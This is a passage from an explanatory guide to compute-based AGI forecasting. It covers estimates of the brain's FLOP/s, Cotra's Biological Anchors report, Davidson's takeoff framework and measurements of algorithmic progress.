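2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second.
3. Each arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, so many people expect the average firing rate to be higher than it is. But firing uses energy, and one study of the cortex calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, which makes neurons look more active than they are.

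Earlier estimates used much higher rates. Bostrom's upper estimate in 1998 multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations a second. With one signal a second, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second in 1999 and got 2 × 10¹⁶. These figures share a method, so they don't independently confirm one another, and they are all wrong if the method is wrong.

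The figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can do with one addition. In a real synapse the effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith goes up to 100 to leave room for details that nobody understands yet.

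A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, and it may have to check many times a second even if the neuron stays silent. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Steps a second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple unit used in many artificial networks | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
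| The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of charge through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks a computer could match the brain's performance without solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, so his range for neuron firing is the same as his range for synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

The brain also learns by changing its synapses, and many of these changes are rare compared with spikes. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines where many synapses sit disappeared and formed over two weeks. The usual method for training artificial networks takes about twice as much computing as running them without learning. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, though he counts it among the largest uncertainties.

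Other signals probably add little to the estimate. Neuropeptides spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells, and releasing one packet of them may take several hundred spikes. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy. The range therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for human-level intelligence, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned toward low figures. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. They can't yet record all the signals that reach a single neuron in a living brain, so they can't test whether a simple model handles those signals correctly.

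Two other methods provide rough checks. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates how much communication the brain does, because moving data often limits a computer more than arithmetic does. It finds that signals cross the brain's connections roughly 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times each second. A computer's FLOP/s tends to be about 500 times its rate on the same measure. If brains had the same ratio, they would do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts has not investigated whether this ratio holds for brains.

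The other check uses energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's bound, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations a second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but it is one reason he doubts that the requirement is much above 10²¹.

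### Simulating the brain in more detail

The calculations so far assume that a computer can ignore most of what happens inside a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the cost of including it. They multiplied the number of things a simulation has to track by the FLOP for each update and the number of updates a second:

| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | FLOP per update | Updates a second | FLOP/s |
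|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁷ |
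| Where those complexes are | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 1 million | 10³⁰ |
| Every molecule | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith points out that the figure for individual spikes seems to contain an error, because 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000 is 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. With the corrected figure, the requirement rises by 24 orders of magnitude between spikes and molecules. Ten of these come from the larger number of items and two from the extra work per item. The other twelve come from shorter time steps, because molecules move so fast that the simulation has to update them 10¹⁵ times a second.

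Simulations suggest that the middle of the table is about right. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ simplified neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in total, which is not far below the table's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for spikes. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse brain implies about 10¹⁷ for a human brain.

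Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computing. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, each divided into six sections, on a supercomputer rated at 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds, which at the rated speed is about 3 billion FLOP per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Only about 7 million of the 3 billion FLOP are needed to solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for six sections. Most of the work went into the synapses, and supercomputers rarely reach their rated speed.

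Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the model of individual spikes would need 8,000 terabytes. Izhikevich had far less memory, so his program regenerated the connections each time it needed them, which makes the method poorly suited to copying a particular brain. A single H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate for speed but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model would take 100,000 H100s. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone could therefore be too early.

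### Why some estimates are much higher

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the $2.50 an hour they assume for an H100, a machine with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $2.50 an hour to run, and one with 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

One estimate starts from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It adds three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one, and two more because a neuron processes its inputs all the time, not only when it fires. The argument for the second increase is that estimating a neuron's work from its spikes is like estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s.

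The main evidence for the first correction is a study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. For the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range.

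Carlsmith knew of this result and gave it little weight. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expect that a smaller network could model the neuron. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also trained their network to predict voltages and individual spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not depend on such precision. And a system can take a supercomputer to predict without being a powerful computer itself, as hurricanes show.

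The second correction is partly mistaken. Carlsmith does count spikes when he estimates the computation synapses need, but for firing he assumes that every neuron needs an update 100 to 10,000 times a second, whether or not it fires. The objection is stronger against his synapse estimate. He calculates that if synapses also needed an update every millisecond, the brain would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per update. That would be higher than his central estimate but still at least a hundred times lower than theirs.

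The dispute is mostly about what happens inside the neuron, and nobody has the evidence to settle it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, which seems excessive for storing one number. But cells need a lot of machinery just to stay alive and keep a synapse's strength stable. As a test, Beniaguev and colleagues have suggested teaching a single living neuron a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

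### What drives the spread

| Source | Basis | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith | Synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, central estimate 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses and a high firing rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Low and high estimates | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| AI Impacts | Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Mouse simulation, scaled by synapses | 10¹⁷ |
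| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulation of individual spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Complex neurons that compute constantly | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |
| Landauer's bound | 20 watts of power | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulation of currents inside neurons | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulation of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

Nearly all of this spread comes from assumptions about how much of the brain's detail matters and how often a computer has to update it. Uncertainty about the brain's basic numbers adds much less, since the synapse count and the average firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of about ten. For example, Carlsmith's calculation gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one spike a second and need 1 FLOP per spike. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the same number of synapses but update each one 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update, which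 makes the result 10,000 times higher.

The estimates are also for different kinds of programs. The lower ones are for a program that does what the brain does by any efficient means, while the higher ones are mostly for a program that copies how the brain does it. The estimate for simulating every molecule exceeds Landauer's bound by 21 orders of magnitude, so nearly all of that computing would go into reproducing the physics of brain tissue. Someone forecasting whole brain emulation may need the higher estimates, but the lower ones are more relevant to AGI in general.

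Better counts of neurons or synapses would therefore narrow the range only slightly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the same circuit at several levels of detail to find out which details researchers can leave out without changing its behavior. This requires a circuit whose correct behavior researchers already know, and they have few of those so far.

### Running a mind and training one

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom based their dates on the speed needed to run a mind. But even with a computer that fast, someone still has to create a human-level program to run on it. In machine learning, developers create the program by training it, which requires a total amount of computing (in FLOP), not just a speed (in FLOP/s).

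A person's upbringing gives a rough idea of the difference. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of 18. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to do the same computation at their rated speed.

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | H100s needed to run one mind | FLOP in 18 years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
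|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | A hundredth of one | 6 × 10²¹ | 10 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 6 × 10²³ | 16 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 66 days |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1,800 years |

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run the mind but would need 18 years to train it. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers up to 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the result into every robot. A computer 1,000 times as powerful could complete 18 years of learning in about a week. But Moravec based his predicted date on when a $1,000 computer could run the finished program, and he did not estimate how much computing the training would take.

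The computing a human brain does during upbringing is probably a low estimate for training, because present methods learn much less from each example than people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. An image recognition network called ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Developers also need computing for the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful training run.

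AI developers had trained models with more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the early 2020s, but those models fell well short of human abilities. Either the brain performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a machine needs more training than a child does.

A machine might need more computing than a child does, because a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers may have to redo some of that search. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt this matters much, because they think the genome is too small to contain the results of so much computing. But the genome's size limits only how much information evolution passed on, not how much trial and error it took to find it.

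Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their estimate of the brain's computing speed by 30 years of learning, since many skilled jobs take about that long to master, and get about 10³⁰ FLOP. They get nearly 10³⁵ FLOP when they start instead from a chipmaker's estimate for training a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Carlsmith's work to produce a wider set of training estimates, ranging from a single lifetime of learning to all of evolution.

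### If engineers build differently from evolution

All these figures come from one design, the human brain, and engineers have no reason to copy it. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might make you confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you still wouldn't know whether 10,000 would do, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge building.

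Human-level intelligence might therefore need less computing than the brain does. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic better than any person with vastly less computing than a brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expects that at least some tasks use most of the brain's capacity and that the brain does them nearly as efficiently as possible. If he is right, a machine that can do everything a person can would need roughly as much computing as a brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

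In practice, human-level AI could also need more computing than the brain does. Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the right program, the programs that engineers can find may be much less efficient, like early versions of most machines. The brain also has to fit in a skull and run on 20 watts, whereas a data center can use millions of times as much power, so developers can accept an inefficient program if it gets them a working system sooner.

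Still, the brain shows that a physical system of roughly this size can produce human-level intelligence. A forecaster without that example would have no reason to choose 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁵ or 10⁵⁰. But the objection does affect the width of the range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80 percent chance that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Applied to Carlsmith's central estimate, that range would run from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, before adding the uncertainty about the brain itself.

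## Turn the two estimates into a date and an error range

A forecaster who has estimated how much computing AGI needs, and how fast the available amount is growing, can calculate the wait with one division:

T = G / g

The wait in years is T = G/g, where G is the gap between the computing available now and the amount needed, in orders of magnitude, and g is the growth in available computing, in orders of magnitude a year. For example, if AGI needs 100,000 times more training compute than any developer can afford today, G is 5. If g is 0.5, the wait is ten years. G and g have to describe the same quantity, so dividing a gap in training compute by the growth of chip speed would give a meaningless date.

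### The error in years

Let sG be the typical error in the gap and sg the typical error in the growth rate. Their effect on the date follows in three steps:

1. If the gap is larger than expected by sG, growth has to cover that many more orders of magnitude, which takes sG / g years.
2. If growth is slower than expected by sg, the shortfall repeats every year. After T years it adds up to T × sg orders of magnitude, which take about T × sg / g years to make up.
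3. If the two errors are unrelated, they sometimes cancel, so the forecaster adds their squares and takes the square root.

The result is

error in years ≈ √(sG² + T² × sg²) / g

The square root is the total error in orders of magnitude, and dividing it by g converts it to years. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true date should fall within that many years of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

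As an invented example, suppose the gap is 5 orders of magnitude, with an error of 2. AGI would then need between a thousand and ten million times more computing than is available now.

| Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Wait | Error if growth is known exactly | Error if growth is uncertain by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 29.4 years | 11.8 years | 13.2 years |
| 0.7 | 7.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.2 years |
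| 1.0 | 5.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |

The first rate is roughly the recent growth rate of price-performance, and the second is that of training compute for leading language models. Reaching the third would probably also require better algorithms.

The uncertainty about the requirement is the same in all three rows, but the error in the date shrinks from about 12 years to 2 as growth gets faster. A tenfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by 1 / g years, which is almost six years at the slowest rate and one year at the fastest. When growth is fast, people who disagree greatly about how much computing AGI needs can still roughly agree on when it will arrive.

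The last column shows that uncertainty in the growth rate matters less here than uncertainty in the gap. With a gap of 5 orders of magnitude, a 20 percent error in the growth rate has the same effect as an error of one order of magnitude in the gap. The growth rate would have to be uncertain by 40 percent to contribute as much to the error range as the gap does.

The formula works only for fairly small errors in growth. If growth is 0.17 a year, give or take 0.05, a gap of exactly 5 takes 23 years to close at the high rate and 42 at the low one. The central estimate is 29 years, so the date could be up to 12 years later but only 7 years earlier. To capture this asymmetry, forecasters often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks thousands of gaps and growth rates at random from the plausible ranges, calculates a date for each pair, and counts how many dates fall before each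 year.

### If spending stops growing

The fast rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year comes mostly from rising budgets. At that rate, the first four years cover 2.8 of a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. If spending then stops growing while chips keep improving at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, the remaining 2.2 take another 13 years.

| Gap | Wait at a constant 0.7 a year | Wait if spending stops growing after four years |
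|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 7 years | 17 years |
| 7 | 10 years | 29 years |

The central forecast is now ten years later, and the error is back to about 12 years either way. The forecaster is no less certain about the requirement, but that uncertainty now widens the range of dates far more because slow growth has to cover the last part of the gap. A narrow range of dates based on fast growth is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that investors will keep paying.

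### The Biological Anchors report

Cotra (2020) makes the fullest use of this method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called the Biological Anchors report. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associates it with world economic growth of about 30 percent a year instead of 3 percent.

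Cotra asked how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020. She was unsure which comparison with biology was the right one, so she used six. Three of them, the neural network anchors, start from the speed of the brain:

1. A transformative model runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs.
2. At the ratio of computing to size found in existing networks, such a model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
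3. Training compute = F × H × N, where F is the model's speed, H is the length of each training example in seconds, and N is the number of examples. N grows somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters.

Cotra calls H the effective horizon length. It measures how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance, with time counted as a person working at the same pace would experience it. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from each sentence, so its horizon may be only seconds. A model learning to master a new profession might have to practice learning whole skills, with each attempt taking months. Cotra thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one second to many years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

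For the medium horizon, the calculation is roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 3 × 10⁴ seconds × 10¹⁴ examples, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The other three anchors work differently:

- **Lifetime.** A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI needs much more experience than people do. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.
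- **Genome.** The model runs as fast as in the neural network anchors but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Each example lasts years, because evolution tested each genome over a whole generation.
- **Evolution.** Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ creatures with brains like a roundworm's, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

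She then adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, so she ruled out anything lower and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median tenfold, to 10²⁸ FLOP.

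| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% |

Each anchor also has a wide range, so the combined estimate spans a wider range than the anchors' medians do. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined estimate gives meaningful probability to amounts from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

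Cotra set the weights by judgment. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and an 80 percent chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She divided the 80 percent among the long-horizon anchor and the four anchors that require less computation, according to how plausible each seemed. For instance, she gave the genome anchor little weight because mice have about as much DNA as people. If genome size determined how much computation training takes, a model that learns new video games about as well as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

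### From the requirement to a date

To find out when someone could afford these amounts, Cotra forecast three kinds of growth:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. After that, spending can rise to at most 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, a limit she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
- **Price-performance.** The computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years.
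- **Algorithms.** The computing needed halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The total improvement can't exceed two to five orders of magnitude.

A simplified calculation with her median for the medium horizon shows how these fit together:

1. In 2025 a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶.
2. By 2040 price-performance has doubled six times and the budget is $100 billion. A developer can afford 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
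3. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the requirement a thousandfold, the most she allows for this anchor, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.
4. The remaining gap is 1.1 orders of magnitude. Spending and price-performance together grow by 0.25 a year, so the gap closes about four years later, in 2044.

The same arithmetic gives about 2036 for the short horizon and the early 2060s for the long one. The requirement rises by three and a half orders of magnitude from short to medium, and by the same amount from medium to long. But the first step adds about eight years and the second nearly twenty, because by the late 2040s spending has reached its cap and algorithms have stopped improving.

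Cotra repeated the calculation for the whole range of requirements. As Astral Codex Ten reports, she found a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The last figure can't exceed 90 percent, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computation than the evolution anchor.

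Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that these are dates when one training run becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. It could arrive later or earlier than the proxy suggests. In the near term, a company with enough computing might still lack the training data or need years for testing. In the long term, somebody may find a method that needs a smaller training run. Cotra treated the result as a central estimate because she couldn't tell which effect was larger. Her forecast is therefore a version of claim (c), that hardware sets the date, in which the software arrives on average just as the hardware becomes affordable. It doesn't support claim (b), that hardware sets an earliest date, because a method that needs a smaller training run could arrive first.

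### How much the assumptions matter

Astral Codex Ten changed the inputs, giving more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to the genome anchor. It also cut the spending cap to 0.1 percent of GDP and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in computing prices, and faster algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

This result offers little reassurance, because some of the changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a better test. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about computing prices, training budgets and algorithms. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's training requirements unchanged. The median date moved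 from around 2050 to around 2090.

Most of the 40 years came from slower growth. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and price-performance every 4.1 years, which together add 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Hadshar lists both doubling times as 2.5 years in Cotra's model, which gives 0.24 a year. The median was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most optimistic answers and after 2100 with their most pessimistic.

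With the superforecasters' own numbers in it, the model implied a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave a median of 3.75 percent. They probably rejected Cotra's training requirements or the method itself. The error range of a forecast like this doesn't include the chance that the model's structure is wrong.

Astral Codex Ten raises a different worry about Cotra's six anchors. Four of them give dates within twenty years of 2050, although the basic estimates behind them differ by up to seventeen orders of magnitude. A skeptic might suspect that she chose her assumptions to reach a date that already sounded reasonable. Her formula could explain some of the agreement without such bias. While spending, chips and algorithms are all improving, the gap between available and required computation shrinks by an order of magnitude about every three years in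 her model, so very different requirements produce similar dates. But this explanation depends on her growth rates, which she also chose partly by judgment.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's growth rates don't depend on how capable AI becomes. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added the possibility that AI systems help develop better AI. He mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

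Davidson measured progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. His best guess was that AI would need 10³² FLOP of effective compute to perform 20 percent of tasks and 10³⁶ to perform all of them. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

He first calculated how long crossing the gap would take if AI didn't help. Effective compute would initially grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because developers would use a rising share of the world's AI chips for their largest training run. Once that share couldn't rise further, growth would fall to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 4 / 0.5, or eight years.

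Davidson then simulated the economy in more detail, including spending on chip research, software research and training. Extra bottlenecks lengthened the eight years to about twelve. Letting AI do part of the work shortened them to about five:

1. A larger training run produces AI that can automate more tasks, including tasks in chip design and software research.
2. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which roughly doubles the output.
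3. Developers can run far more AI workers than there are human researchers, which raises output further. The tasks that only people can do limit this gain, and Davidson guessed that the total increase from automating half the tasks would be between twofold and eightfold.
4. Faster research improves chips and algorithms sooner, so the next training run is larger still.

With this feedback, a forecaster can no longer divide the whole gap by one growth rate. Suppose, for example, that the gap is four orders of magnitude, and that growth is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the first, 0.75 over the second, 1.0 over the third and 1.5 over the fourth. The four steps take 2, 1.3, 1 and 0.7 years, or five years in total, instead of the eight they would take at a constant 0.5. If the gap turned out to be five orders of magnitude and growth reached 2 a year over the last one, AGI would arrive only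 half a year later. Feedback therefore makes the date less sensitive to the size of the gap, unlike a halt in spending growth, which makes it more sensitive.

When Davidson varied all his assumptions in a Monte Carlo simulation, the median time from 20 percent to full automation was about three years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Biological Anchors by his account. He kept Cotra's training requirements but got an earlier date because he let training budgets grow larger and included the speedup from AI research. He also allowed for developers running enormous numbers of AI systems at once, which could bring full automation sooner.

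The evidence for the feedback is much weaker than the evidence for the hardware trend. Davidson had only loosely relevant data on how much unautomated tasks slow down the rest, and he describes one of his figures for this effect as a wild guess. He also left out shortages of training data and delays between building a system and using it, both of which would make the dates later. His result is good evidence that faster research could change the date by about a decade, but not that AGI will arrive in 2043.

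### Mistakes to look for

The easiest mistake to spot is a single value where the forecaster needs a range. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and a date based on that figure alone can't show how the answer changes if the right one is 10¹⁷. A forecast can also contain a range for one input and single values for the others. Cotra used a wide range for the requirement but one path each for spending and prices, so her probabilities left out much of the uncertainty about growth. She covered some of it with separate conservative and aggressive versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the results:

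| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Someone who quotes only the 18 percent makes the forecast look far more exact than it was.

A probability may also depend on arbitrary weights. Cotra's chance of almost 80 percent by 2100 includes her 10 percent weight on requirements above the evolution anchor, but she wrote that a weight closer to 25 percent would also be defensible. If the other weights shrank in proportion, the chance by 2100 would fall to about 65 percent, even though the facts about computers and brains would be the same. Readers can instead look at the date for each anchor and apply their own weights. Another option is to estimate the requirement without biological anchors, as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does. Its structure is similar to Cotra's, but it bases the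 requirement on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. This removes the weights, but the forecast then depends on how well those formulas hold for much larger models.

Many forecasts hold growth constant for decades. Hadshar, for example, took the growth rates that the superforecasters predicted for 2024 to 2050 and applied them until 2100. Fast growth in spending is especially unlikely to last that long. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* argues that investors would rather increase computing in steps of about tenfold than a thousandfold at once, so that they can check the returns before paying for the next step. Larger projects also take longer to prepare. If three tenfold steps took one, two and three years, the thousandfold increase would take six years, but a forecaster who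 extended the first step's pace would expect three. Forecasters who extend a growth rate should therefore explain why it would last that long, and give a second date for the case where it ends early.

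## Account for better algorithms, data and training

The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time as researchers find better network designs, cleaner training data and more efficient training procedures. This fall is called algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name because much of the gain comes from data. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three and a half years, but most measurements since then show it halving faster.

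### Measuring algorithmic progress

The usual method is to hold performance fixed:

1. Choose a test, and a score that some model reached years ago.
2. Find out how much training compute that model used.
3. Find the smallest amount with which newer methods reach the same score.
4. Divide the old amount by the new one, and convert the ratio to a yearly factor.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace made an early comparison of the gains from better algorithms and better hardware, covering fields such as chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. She found that algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the method to neural networks that recognize images. They found that by 2019 a newer network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training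 compute. The compute required had therefore fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results from 2012 to 2023, without retraining any old models, and fitted a formula in which performance depends on a model's size, its training data and the year. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Growth in training compute contributed even more to overall progress than better algorithms did. But as with Thompson and colleagues' method, it is hard to separate the effects of computing and ideas this way.

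Prices provide another measure. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition between sellers and cheaper chips. When they looked only at models that anyone can download and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year. This is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but it measures the cost of running a model rather than training one. Developers can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which makes training more expensive.

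The result also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Suppose two developers reach the same score in the same year, one with 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 10²⁶. If a third developer reaches that score a year later with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency has improved about threefold relative to the first model and 33-fold relative to the second. To measure how fast the best methods improve, a forecaster should start from the most efficient model of its time.

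### How much of the gain is data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of data and models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than three hours at its rated speed. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

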